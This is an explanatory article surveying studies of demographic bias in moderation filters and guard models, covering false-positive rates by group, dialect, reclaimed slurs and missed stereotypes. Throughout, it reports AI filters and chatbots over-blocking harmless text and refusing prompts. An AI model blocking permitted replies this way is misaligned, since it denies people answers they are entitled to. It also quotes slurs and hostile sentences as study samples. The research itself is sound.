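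Rewriting works well for exclusionary wording such as "Every chairman must bring his own notes", where the gendered words add nothing, but it does little for subtle stereotyping. For example, "Maria kept the office cheerful while David set the strategy" contains no pronouns to replace. Replacing the names would hide the stereotype but also remove the information about who did what.

In many other languages, gender affects more than pronouns. An Italian professor is "il professore" if male and "la professoressa" if female, so the article and noun change, and adjectives often do too. *GFG* (2024), a set of tests for gender-fair Italian, includes the newer form "lə professorə", whose final letter marks neither gender. A program that uses this form has to change every word that agrees with the noun, because any word it misses leaves the sentence gendered and ungrammatical.

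*GeNRe* (2025) avoids new endings in French by using collective nouns. For example, "les policiers sont arrivés" (the policemen have arrived) could become "la police est arrivée" (the police have arrived). The verb becomes singular and its ending changes to match "police", which is grammatically feminine but does not indicate the officers' gender. This works only for groups, and it can lose details such as how many officers came. Few languages have settled neutral pronouns and endings, as *NeuTral Rewriter* notes, so a developer may have to choose a form that some readers find unfamiliar or incorrect.

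## Whose harmless text is blocked most often?

A filter that wrongly flags 5% of harmless text overall may flag 2% of harmless text about one group and 20% about another. No single group has the highest rate in every audit. Audits have found high rates for text about non-Christian religions, women, and gay and transgender people, but also for text about men and white people. Some of these differences come from the filters and some from the texts chosen to test them, and published figures often don't separate the two.

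### Five services and nine groups

Proebsting and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard, Google's text moderation service, Perspective, and Anthropic's Claude. Claude is a general language model, so they gave it a short moderation prompt that Anthropic had published. They tagged each text by which of these nine groups, if any, it concerned: men, women, white, non-white, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT and disability.

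The team used two kinds of text. About 544,000 texts were traditional test material for moderation, mostly online comments that people had labelled for toxicity or hate. Another 24,000 stood in for the longer and more creative writing that people request from language models. Despite the name "generative AI data", most were summaries of films and television episodes from Wikipedia and similar sites. The rest came from a collection that OpenAI made for testing moderation filters. The team labelled the summaries by age rating, counting a film's plot as harmless if the film was rated PG-13 or milder.

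For services that return a yes-or-no flag, the suppression ratio for a group g is

ratio(g) = FPR(g) / FPR(all texts),

where FPR is the false-positive rate. If a service wrongly flags 4% of all harmless texts and 10% of harmless texts about Muslims, the ratio for Muslims is 2.5. Nearly every group can have a ratio above 1, because the overall rate includes texts that mention no group.

Google and Perspective return scores, so the team divided the median score of harmless texts about each group by the median for all harmless texts. This version is harder to interpret because a ratio of 2 could mean a median of 0.04 for the group and 0.02 overall, which would block nothing at a normal threshold. The table gives the worst-affected group for each service.

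| Service | Measure | Traditional texts | Plots and similar texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flags | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| OpenAI | Median score | Non-Christian, 3.26 | Women, 1.88 |
| Llama Guard | Flags | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Claude | Flags | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |
| Google | Median score | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
| Perspective | Median score | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |

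OpenAI's endpoint had the highest ratio, but Claude flagged the largest share of a group's harmless text. OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged only 3% of the plots and similar texts overall, so its ratio of 5.05 means that it flagged about 15% of the harmless ones about men. Claude wrongly flagged 8% overall and about 25% of the harmless texts about men, or 113 texts.

Perspective did best, with ratios close to 1 for most groups. Proebsting and colleagues credit Jigsaw's long work on the problem. Jigsaw may also have had an advantage because it created more than four fifths of the traditional test material.

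On the traditional texts, the less powerful group in each pair usually had the higher ratio. Women had a higher ratio than men, non-Christians than Christians, and LGBT people than straight people. Race was the exception, with Claude's ratio at 1.97 for text about white people and 1.25 for text about non-white people. OpenAI's flags showed a similar gap. The plots showed no consistent pattern. Only text about straight people and Christians was mostly free of extra flags.

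### What the services object to

Among the services that report a category, the category wrongly assigned to harmless text differed by group. These services were more likely to flag harmless text about disability as self-harm, text about gay or straight people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful. The religion errors could block a chatbot's summary of the history of Islam for a student. Blocking a reply about living with depression as self-harm could be worse, since the person asking may need the answer.

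Some of the categories in Google's service are only topics, such as health, politics, and religion and belief. The team used each text's highest score in any category, so a plot about a rabbi can get a high score simply because it concerns religion. Google's service gave non-Christian plots high scores in the religion category, which probably accounts for part of the 3.58 in the table. A developer who didn't want to block religion could ignore that category.

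The team also read samples of 50 texts that each service had wrongly flagged or scored highly. In the traditional material, 42 of OpenAI's 50 and 35 of Claude's were about politics. Among the plots and similar texts, violence was the most common subject for every service except Llama Guard. Of Llama Guard's 50, 34 contained no politics, religion, sex, violence, hate or bias, and many looked innocent.

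Political comments are difficult to test because the labels and the services followed different rules. By the study's counts, Claude flagged about 63% of the comments about white people that were labeled harmless in Jigsaw's main collection. Jigsaw's raters had looked for toxicity, but Anthropic's prompt also told Claude to block "harmful misinformation or conspiracy theories". One flagged comment complains about "cultural Marxists", a phrase associated with a conspiracy theory. Claude may have followed its instructions correctly in such cases, even though the study counted them as false positives.

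### How much depends on the test texts?

Much of the surprising result for men may come from how the team assembled the texts. For example, a filter that ignores identity might wrongly flag 30% of the harmless texts in a difficult collection and 5% of those in an easy one. If half the harmless texts about men came from the difficult collection, the filter would flag 17.5% of them. If only 13% of the harmless texts about women came from there, it would flag about 8% of them. The rate for men would be about twice as high, even though the filter treats everyone alike.

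The real collections had a similar imbalance. Of the 784 plots and similar texts about men, 384 came from OpenAI's moderation collection, compared with 400 of the 3,114 about women. The study's counts imply that Claude wrongly flagged about 31% of the harmless texts in OpenAI's collection, against 8% of the whole set. Another sign that pooling inflated the figure for men is that their pooled Claude ratio was 2.96, while no group had a ratio above 2.57 in any single collection with the same labels.

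The team also chose films about men and films about women in different ways. The films about women were ones that pass the Bechdel test, which requires two named women to talk to each other about something other than a man. The films about men came from lists of films about brothers, kings, princes, and fathers and their children, along with a list from Reddit. Films about kings probably contain more battles than films that pass the Bechdel test, and the services tended to flag violence.

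Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that differences between plots could explain some of the gaps. They still found more false flags or higher scores for most groups after using a regression to account for each text's length, its source and any slurs in it. Text about non-Christian religions fared worse on every service. But the regression could not account for how violent or political each text was, because the team had no measure of either.

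Dixon and colleagues' template sentences, which differ only in the identity term, allow a better check. They were part of the traditional material, and the team reported separate ratios for them:

| Group | OpenAI flags | Llama Guard | Claude | Perspective scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBT | 3.59 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 3.60 |
| Straight | 1.83 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 2.28 |
| Men | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.91 | 0.46 |
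| White | 0.00 | 1.15 | 5.15 | 1.29 |
| Non-Christian | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

OpenAI's ratio of 5.05 for men falls to zero. The ratios for non-Christian religions also drop below 1 on all four services in the table, which suggests that the extra flags on ordinary texts come mostly from the surrounding subject matter rather than from words like "Muslim" alone. Google's service, which isn't in the table, had the same high ratio of 2.16 for Christian and non-Christian terms, as expected from a category that detects religion.

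Other gaps remain. Perspective still gave higher scores to sentences with terms for gay people, and Claude flagged roughly a third of the harmless sentences that named white people. OpenAI's ratio for LGBT terms was high, at 3.59, but it reflects only 79 flags on about 7,400 sentences, or 1%. OpenAI had trained its endpoint on sentences built the same way, so its low rates may not carry over to natural writing.

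Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, raised the same objection to comparing groups on ready-made test sets. Their own audit of five commercial services, which they queried in 2024, shows how much the choice of texts matters. These are false-positive rates for the same services on four collections:

| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | SBIC | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
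| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 21.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 9.0% | 41.1% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 12.9% | 44.2% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 32.0% | 61.2% |
| Google | 39.1% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 76.8% |

Perspective blocks harmless text 35 times as often in HateXplain as in ToxiGen. If a group's texts came mainly from HateXplain, its harmless text would therefore appear to be blocked very often, regardless of how the filter responds to the group's name.

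Some gaps were too large to dismiss even within a single collection. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people toxic, although half of them were harmless, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. Hartmann and colleagues found that, across the services, harmless text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people was flagged too often, while text about women was classified most accurately. After swapping group names in otherwise identical sentences and examining how much each word contributed to a score, they concluded that the services often rely on identity terms such as "black", as earlier toxicity classifiers did. In a separate identity-swap study, however, gaps in false positives largely disappeared once the rest of the wording was held fixed.

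Identity terms cause some false positives, but the groups affected and the size of the effect vary between services. A developer therefore can't use a published ranking to predict which groups a particular filter will affect most. They could find out more directly by running the filter on matched sentences, and then on harmless replies from their own product.

### Women and transgender people in web text

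*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* compares four filters for training data with three guard models on sentences from a large web crawl. The filters are Shutterstock's list of mostly sexual words, a list of slurs from Hatebase, and two classifiers called Dolma and HateBERT. The guard models are Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, each with about 8 billion parameters. Software identified the people and groups mentioned in each sentence.

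Shutterstock's list and all three guard models flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, and women more often than men:

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

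The paper concludes that all the filters over-flag transgender people, but its figures don't support this. The Hatebase list flagged 3.5% of transgender mentions and 5.7% of cisgender ones. Dolma flagged the two groups at similar rates, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing in either group.

These are flag rates, not false-positive rates, because nobody had labelled all the sentences as harmless or harmful. They also don't describe ordinary web text. According to the paper, they come from sentences that at least one of the four data filters had flagged. That can't be exactly right, because the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions would then total at least 100%, and they add up to only 77%. Still, the sample is clearly unusual, since a word list flags almost half the sentences in it.

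Selecting sentences this way can create a gap between groups. Suppose most sentences about women entered the sample because they contained a sexual word, while more of those about men entered because of an insult. A guard model that is strict about sexual content would flag more of the sentences about women even if gender had no effect on its decisions. The audit's most extreme result suggests that something like this happened. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans and only 6.5% of those mentioning Western Europeans. But Shutterstock's list also flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, so nearly all contained a word from a mostly sexual list. Many probably came from pornographic or escort websites, and Llama Guard may have flagged them for that reason.

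The effect on a model's users could still be serious. If most mentions of transgender people on the web appear near sexual words, a filter triggered by those words will remove more of the web's text about transgender people, including harmless text.

The team measured how closely the systems agreed using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

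A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two filters each flag half of all texts, they will agree on half of the texts by chance, so agreement on three quarters gives a kappa of 0.5.

Shutterstock's list had a kappa of 0.50 with both Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, and 0.25 with Llama Guard. Qwen3Guard agreed more with this list of words than with Llama Guard, with which it had a kappa of 0.30. Replacing a blocklist with a guard model may therefore change fewer decisions than a developer would expect. The agreement doesn't prove that guard models merely look for sexual words, because text that contains such words often is sexual.

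Two people read 500 of the sentences to find out how many flags were mistakes. They would have kept 88.5% of what the data filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. One of those sentences describes two film characters, "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen". It contains a word that many lists treat as a slur, but the writer admires both characters.

The 91.3% can't be read as guard models' general error rate, because the team deliberately chose more sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed, and systems are more likely to be wrong where they disagree. The two readers were linguistics students interning on the project. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.46, because two people who both usually answer "keep" will often agree by chance.

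Their task also differed from an output filter's, because they judged whether removing a document would do more harm than keeping it. They chose to keep an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad", partly because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. That may be a good reason to leave the page in a training collection, but few companies would want their chatbot to write the advertisement. Guard models also check for much more than bias. Among sentences that no data filter had flagged, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy.

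### Dialect

A filter can also penalise a group for how its members write, even when the text never mentions the group. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than features of White-aligned English. The Shutterstock list had a similar effect on the training data in C4.

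*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites more recent evidence that harmful-content detectors disproportionately flag text resembling African American English, even when it doesn't mention race. The paper says a likely cause is that such text makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. A shortage of harmless examples also led earlier classifiers to misjudge text containing the word "gay".

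*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) reports a test on prompts for image generators. One text filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, but 32.4% of the same prompts in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English.

Less is known about how often filters wrongly block dialect in chatbot replies. A chatbot writes in standard English unless someone asks for something else, so these errors would mainly affect people who want dialogue, lyrics or a message in their own way of speaking.

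### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group with affection or pride, which linguists call reclamation. Reclaimed slurs are especially hard for a filter to judge because the same sentence can be friendly from one person and hateful from another. A 2024 study by Rebecca Dorn and colleagues found that harmful-speech detectors performed worst on text by gender-queer writers, the people they were supposed to protect.

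In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the affected groups to judge 300 posts containing the n-word, "bitch" or a slur for gay men. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author didn't. The team compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. The table gives the average difference on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means closer agreement.

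| Slur | Author in the group | Author outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Slur for gay men | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "Bitch" | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word match what the annotators wanted fairly well if every author is an outsider, but badly if every author is Black. No post containing the word scored below 0.40. Perspective also made simpler mistakes with the slur for gay men. For example, it gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used the word in its British sense of "cigarette".

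Many of the posts had no clear right answer. Annotators' agreement on whether an in-group author's post should be reported was about 0.2 for each slur, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each slur had only six to nine annotators, all recruited through networks for people in AI research, so the figures can't represent what whole communities think. But even among these annotators, a filter that satisfied one would often have annoyed another.

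*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested newer systems against the majority label for each post. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, and WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged all of them. Llama Guard 3 also flagged many reclaimed uses, usually as hate, although friendly uses don't fit its definition of hate. On the n-word, nearly every system matched the annotators' labels less often than expected by chance. General language models did no better overall than specialised guard models.

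A written definition of reclamation improved the results of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3. ShieldGemma improved the most after the team added a sentence to its policy allowing reclaimed language. The sentence lowered its scores by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for hateful ones. Much of the gain therefore came from making ShieldGemma more lenient in general, which also makes it more likely to miss real abuse.

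The systems in this test are mostly from 2024, and newer models may understand the posts better. WildGuard may also have been at a disadvantage, because its developers built it to check chatbot conversations and the test used isolated social media posts. But the text often doesn't show who is speaking, so even a better model would lack that information.

That problem is different for an output filter because a chatbot isn't a member of any of these groups. Treating the n-word as an outsider's word is therefore a reasonable default when the chatbot speaks for itself. The default fails when the words are someone else's, for example when a Black novelist asks for help with dialogue or a user wants to discuss a song. The filter would need the whole conversation to recognise such cases, and even then it would have to rely on what users say about who they are.

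Counter-speech, which answers or criticises hateful remarks, is likely to be more common in chatbot replies than reclaimed slurs. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a small guard model wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs 52% of the time and counter-speech 64% to 66% of the time. Its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, so a test on hate speech was outside its intended use. A similar error rate on replies would still be a serious fault. A teenager who asks a chatbot why a classmate's insult is offensive needs an answer that mentions the insult, and a filter like this could block that answer.

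## How much biased wording do filters miss in a single passage?

A user who runs into a wrongly blocked reply can complain about it. A stereotype that gets through looks like any other reply, so researchers usually measure misses by running a filter on text that people have already labelled as biased. The results depend heavily on the kind of bias. Here are four kinds that contain no slur or threat, with invented examples:

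| Kind | Example | What a filter would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | "Firefighters depend on each other's strength. Two women joined the crew this year." | A conclusion that the text never states |
| Praise that stereotypes | "Women bring such a gentle touch to management." | A generalisation inside a compliment |
| Occupational assumption | "Ask the nurse whether she can see you on Friday." | A pronoun that nothing in the request supports |
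| Hostility as personal dislike | "I'm sick of working with women like her." | An attack on a group inside a quarrel |

Psychologists call the praise in the second row benevolent sexism, meaning flattering or protective attitudes that cast women as pure, fragile and in need of men's care. Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find it in 300 historical speeches selected by searching for terms about women's suffrage. Two human annotators found hostile sexism in 28 speeches and benevolent sexism in 54. The published rates imply that Claude found about 12 of the 28 and 25 of the 54, so it missed more than half of each kind and did no worse on benevolent sexism than on hostile sexism. About four in five of its flags were correct.

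These speeches are a severe test, much harder to judge than a chatbot's reply to a hospital manager. Half of them run to 890 words or more, the English is old, and the annotators agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences.

Chatbots are more tolerant of flattering stereotypes than of negative ones. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), models refused 13.6% of prompts that asked them to link a racial group with something negative, but only 3.4% of those that asked for a positive link. These refusals came from the models rather than from a filter, but they suggest that more positive stereotypes than negative ones will reach a filter that checks the models' output.

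### Guard models, general models and small classifiers

*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of detectors. Its aim is to find biased text in training data, but the same detectors could check a chatbot's replies. It combines twelve English collections of labelled text, with 46,781 entries in all, covering stereotypes, links between gender and occupation, and hateful or toxic posts. The labels record which of nine characteristics each biased text targets: gender, sexual orientation, disability, age, race, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status or physical appearance.

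The team gave a written policy to one group of models, which included general language models and one guard model, Llama Guard 3, and asked them to judge each text. The policy treats a stereotype as bias whether the trait is positive or negative, but allows text that contradicts, discusses or questions a stereotype. Each model judged the texts with no examples, then with five, then with ten. For each text, software picked the most similar examples from the training half of the data.

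The team trained a second group of much smaller models directly on the labels. Most were encoders, which turn a text into scores instead of writing an answer. Where a model received examples, the table shows its results with ten.

| Detector | Method | Unbiased text flagged | Biased text missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Policy only | 18.4% | 44.0% | 68.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Policy and examples | 18.6% | 35.9% | 75.2 |
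| Llama 3.1 8B | Policy and examples | 74.6% | 2.1% | 87.5 |
| GLM-4 9B | Policy and examples | 77.5% | 2.3% | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Policy and examples | 55.7% | 4.6% | 88.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Policy and examples | 55.2% | 7.5% | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | Trained encoder | 32.8% | 5.0% | 92.0 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | Trained encoder | 22.5% | 4.7% | 93.8 |

The guard model missed over a third of the biased texts even when given examples. The general models missed very few, but they flagged more than half of the unbiased texts. DeBERTa, an encoder, missed about as few biased texts as Llama 3.1 70B and flagged less than half as many unbiased ones. It took about a tenth of a second per text, while Llama took more than half a second. RoBERTa-base took 13 milliseconds.

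F1, which combines precision with the share of biased texts caught, makes the general models look better than they are. The published rates imply that about 74% of the test texts were biased. A filter that flagged every text would therefore have a precision of 74% and miss nothing, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.74 × 1 / (0.74 + 1) = 0.85,

or 85 on the scale in the table. With the policy alone, all four general models scored between 82 and 84. By this measure they did slightly worse than a filter that blocks everything. Ten examples raised them to between 87 and 89, mainly by reducing misses. Llama 3.1 8B flagged even more unbiased text with examples than without.

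These general models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at telling biased wording from unbiased wording. Working out what the rates would mean for a chatbot takes a separate calculation, because most of a chatbot's replies are unbiased.

Llama Guard's miss rate also varied widely across the nine characteristics. With ten examples, its highest and lowest miss rates were 76 percentage points apart, compared with 21 for DeBERTa. Even the encoders had trouble with texts that target two characteristics at once. For text aimed at both gender and race, DeBERTa's miss rate differed by up to 31 points from its rate for text aimed at only one of them, while Llama 3.1 70B's differed by only 9.

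### Open hate and quiet stereotypes

Llama Guard's overall miss rate conceals an enormous range. This table gives F1 scores for some of the collections, with ten examples for the two prompted models:

| Collection | Content | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeBERTa-v2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoQueer | Statements against LGBTQ+ people | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| HateXplain | Hateful and offensive posts | 90 | 92 | 91 |
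| ToxiGen | Machine-written toxic text, mostly implied | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| ImplicitHate | Posts with indirect hate | 81 | 99 | 99 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 50 | 95 | 97 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 36 | 76 | 77 |
| BBQ | Stereotyped answers to questions | 17 | 74 | 95 |
| WinoBias, first part | Gender and occupation | 1 | 42 | 92 |
| BEC-Pro | Gender and occupation | 0 | 92 | 100 |

Llama Guard nearly matched a general model about nine times its size on HateXplain, but it caught none of the biased sentences in BEC-Pro. The difference seems to be whether the wording disparages a group. Majumdar and colleagues class WinoQueer as a collection of stereotypes, yet Llama Guard did best on it, presumably because statements against gay and transgender people resemble the hate that its developers trained it to find.

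The scores for CrowS-Pairs and ImplicitHate convert directly into miss rates. The team's versions of these collections contain only biased text, so every flag is correct and precision is 1. The share caught is then

F1 / (2 − F1),

with F1 written as a fraction. Llama Guard caught 34% of CrowS-Pairs and 68% of ImplicitHate, so it missed about two thirds of the stereotypes and one third of the indirect hate. The formula also shows why Llama 3.1 70B's 95 and 99 deserve little credit. A filter that flagged everything would score 100 on both.

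Llama Guard missed these cases even though its input included a policy that names stereotypes about gender roles and professions, so the gaps in Meta's own categories don't explain the misses. This is good evidence that a developer can't make a guard model detect a new kind of bias just by adding a rule to its input.

### Is "The woman is cooking" biased?

Users may not care about many of Llama Guard's misses on occupations. The policy gives "The woman is cooking" as an example of gender bias and "The woman is physically strong" as an example of safe text. A filter that followed this policy would stop a chatbot from describing a photograph of a woman cooking.

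The labels are adapted from tests that had a different purpose. WinoBias tests whether software links pronouns to occupations according to stereotype. An invented but typical pair is "The mechanic called the receptionist because he had found the fault" and the same sentence with "she". Software that links the pronoun to the right person in only one of these sentences has a gender bias. Neither sentence makes a claim about men or women, and either could be true.

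Other collections also work by comparison. According to *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), StereoSet and RedditBias pair a stereotypical sentence with one that reverses the stereotype, while BBQ has questions with stereotypical, reversed and neutral answers. To test detectors, Majumdar and colleagues had to label each sentence separately. For CrowS-Pairs, they kept only the more biased sentence of each pair.

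Whether this is reasonable depends on the collection. A sentence that calls a group lazy is a stereotype even on its own, but a sentence about a female nurse can only be judged biased by looking at how often a model's nurses are women. A low score on WinoBias or BEC-Pro is therefore weak evidence that a filter misses bias in single passages, while the low scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet are stronger evidence.

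The same problem casts doubt on the near-perfect scores of the trained encoders. DeBERTa scored 100 on BEC-Pro, but so did GPT-2 XL, an older and generally weaker language model that the team also trained. When sentences follow fixed templates, a model can succeed by learning which combinations of gender and job are labeled "biased", without learning what a stereotype is.

Collections that contain only biased text offer another shortcut. If every training example in the style of CrowS-Pairs is biased, a model can learn to recognise the style instead of the bias. Majumdar and colleagues removed 3,657 test texts that closely resembled training examples, which prevents simple memorising but doesn't prevent either shortcut. DeBERTa scored only 77 on StereoSet and 85 on RedditBias, where the texts are more varied and include unbiased ones.

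A fairer test would train classifiers on some of the twelve collections and test them on the others. The study didn't do this, and the ToxiGen-trained classifier's poor results on Implicit Toxicity are discouraging. Small trained encoders are the best detectors in this study, and a developer with labelled replies from their own product has good reason to try one, though the published scores don't predict how well it will do on other kinds of text.

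RedditBias also requires fine distinctions. One of its sentences complains that people "think every black person is a criminal", and it is labelled unbiased because the writer objects to the stereotype. Another says that Arabs are rich and is labelled biased, so a detector has to flag it and pass the first sentence, even though the first is harsher.

### Hostility in the form of an argument

*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) compared 4,745 openly hateful posts with 4,745 texts that support the same positions indirectly, through reasonable-sounding appeals to safety, tradition or fairness. The table gives the share that each detector recognised as hateful.

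| Detector | Type | Open hostility | Reasoned hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | General model | 97.4% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | General model | 91.6% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | General model | 83.0% | 35.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard model | 82.2% | 61.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Guard model | 71.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Guard model | 57.9% | 27.7% |
| HateRoBERTa | Trained encoder | 68.9% | 12.3% |

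Every detector did worse on the reasoned version. HateRoBERTa, trained on labelled hate speech, had the largest drop. This test text did not resemble its training data, and its sharp drop suggests that the excellent encoder scores in the previous study may not carry over to unfamiliar text. Qwen3Guard did worse even though its categories explicitly include bias and stereotypes, so naming a harm in the category list did not ensure that the model could recognise it.

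The test measured only misses, so a detector that flags nearly everything would have ranked first, and Gemma's 97.4% may partly reflect flagging too much. Also, some of the reasoned texts may not be hateful. When three annotators checked 500 of them, the majority found a hostile position in 85%.

To find out why models miss these texts, Su and colleagues gave three general models each text along with the unstated step of its argument. In the firefighter example, that step would be "women make the crew weaker". On the most indirect texts in the study, this raised the share that Qwen3 4B recognised from 23.0% to 92.4%. The team concludes that models can recognise hostility but fail to work out what the text implies. That is plausible, but supplying the missing step also makes an indirect text more open, and these models already handled open texts well. A judge that first writes down what a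 reply implies, as BiasGuard's procedure partly requires, might catch some of the texts that models now miss. General reasoning alone may not be enough, since gpt-oss-20b, which usually reasons before it answers, caught 48.9% of the reasoned texts, fewer than the smaller Gemma.

### Tests of newer guard models and chatbot replies

Few published tests appear to cover how the newest guard models handle stereotypes, and their results are hard to interpret. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) tests Llama Guard 4 on puzzles whose solutions follow a stereotype, reverse it or involve none. Llama Guard received each puzzle with a language model's solution. In each of four runs, it flagged at most three of 504 puzzle variants. All the flagged puzzles concerned health conditions, and Llama Guard classified them as defamation, a category for false claims about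 real people.

The paper treats this as a failure to detect implicit bias. But many of the puzzles contained no stereotype, and in the rest the stereotype was part of an invented set of facts. The paper was studying bias as a difference in how well models solve the two kinds of puzzle, and no filter could find that difference in one solution. The result does suggest that Llama Guard 4 rarely reacts to stereotyped roles.

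Most of the test material so far comes from social media or templates. *DyMT-ESB*, the study in which some biased replies got past ShieldGemma, used actual conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o-mini played the user, starting from a stereotype such as "women are emotional" but avoided stating it directly. The study counts a reply as biased if it endorses the stereotype, or validates, normalises or justifies it without stating it. A reply could meet the second condition by giving a manager tips on "handling the emotional side" of an all-female team.

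About one in five five-turn conversations with Gemma 3 12B contained at least one biased reply. ShieldGemma then checked each question and reply and ended the conversation at the first flag, so any biased reply it missed came from a conversation it had not yet flagged. GPT-4o-mini judged which replies were biased, and its labels matched those of three human readers only moderately well, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Of these tests, this is still the closest to what an output filter does in practice, and most of the bias in the replies was of a kind that a hate category doesn't describe.

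### The same sentence about seven groups

Filters can also miss openly hostile wording, depending on whom it attacks. In 2021, Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short sentences divided into 29 tests, such as threats, profanity, negated hate and quoting hate to criticise it. On HateCheck, classifiers built on BERT at the time made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

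In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) checked whether current language models have the same gap. They used 421 HateCheck templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, that exist for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Only the name of the group changes, as in Dixon and colleagues' template sentences.

Their measure is the excess error for a group g:

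Δ(g) = (1/|T|) Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/6) Σₕ e(t, h) ].

T is the set of templates, e(t, g) is 1 if the model is wrong about template t when it names group g and 0 if it is right, and h runs over the other six groups. A template that the model misses only for women adds 1 to the sum for women. A template missed for both women and immigrants adds 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A template missed for all seven groups adds nothing, because the sentence is equally hard whichever group it names. The measure gives excess misses on the hateful templates and excess false positives on the harmless ones.

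In September 2026, Wang and Song used four models from Chinese developers as judges. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless sentences passed.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates where the verdict depends on the group | Excess misses for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
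| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 points |

All four are excellent by the usual standard, but the gap can't be inferred from their accuracy. DeepSeek Flash has the highest accuracy and the second-largest gap, while MiniMax has the lowest accuracy and a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Apart from women, only immigrants had clear excess misses, at 2.9 points for Hy4.

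Most of the sentences that Hy4 missed were blunt, such as "I have so much disdain for these women." Its explanation described this sentence as strong personal dislike, but not dehumanising, violent or discriminatory. For the same sentence about trans people, its explanation was that disdain for them as a group is hate speech. Wang and Song searched for pairs of explanations that treated a sentence as personal when it was about women but cited protected status when it was about another group. They found such pairs for 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women and caught for other groups, and for 9 of the 16 such templates for DeepSeek.

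Wang and Song treat these explanations only as each model's stated standard. "Women like you" can arguably be read as an attack on one person. So can "trans people like you", but the models didn't apply that reading there.

All four models wrongly flagged personal insults such as "You are human garbage" as hate speech. HateCheck labels that sentence as not hateful because it attacks no group. Such insults made up 24 of the 26 sentences in the whole set that all four models got wrong. Yet some of the models did not flag contempt for women, on the grounds that it was directed at individuals.

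As a possible remedy, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but hardly changed for GLM. None of these changes was statistically significant. The definition may have helped a little, but it didn't close the gap for Hy4 or DeepSeek.

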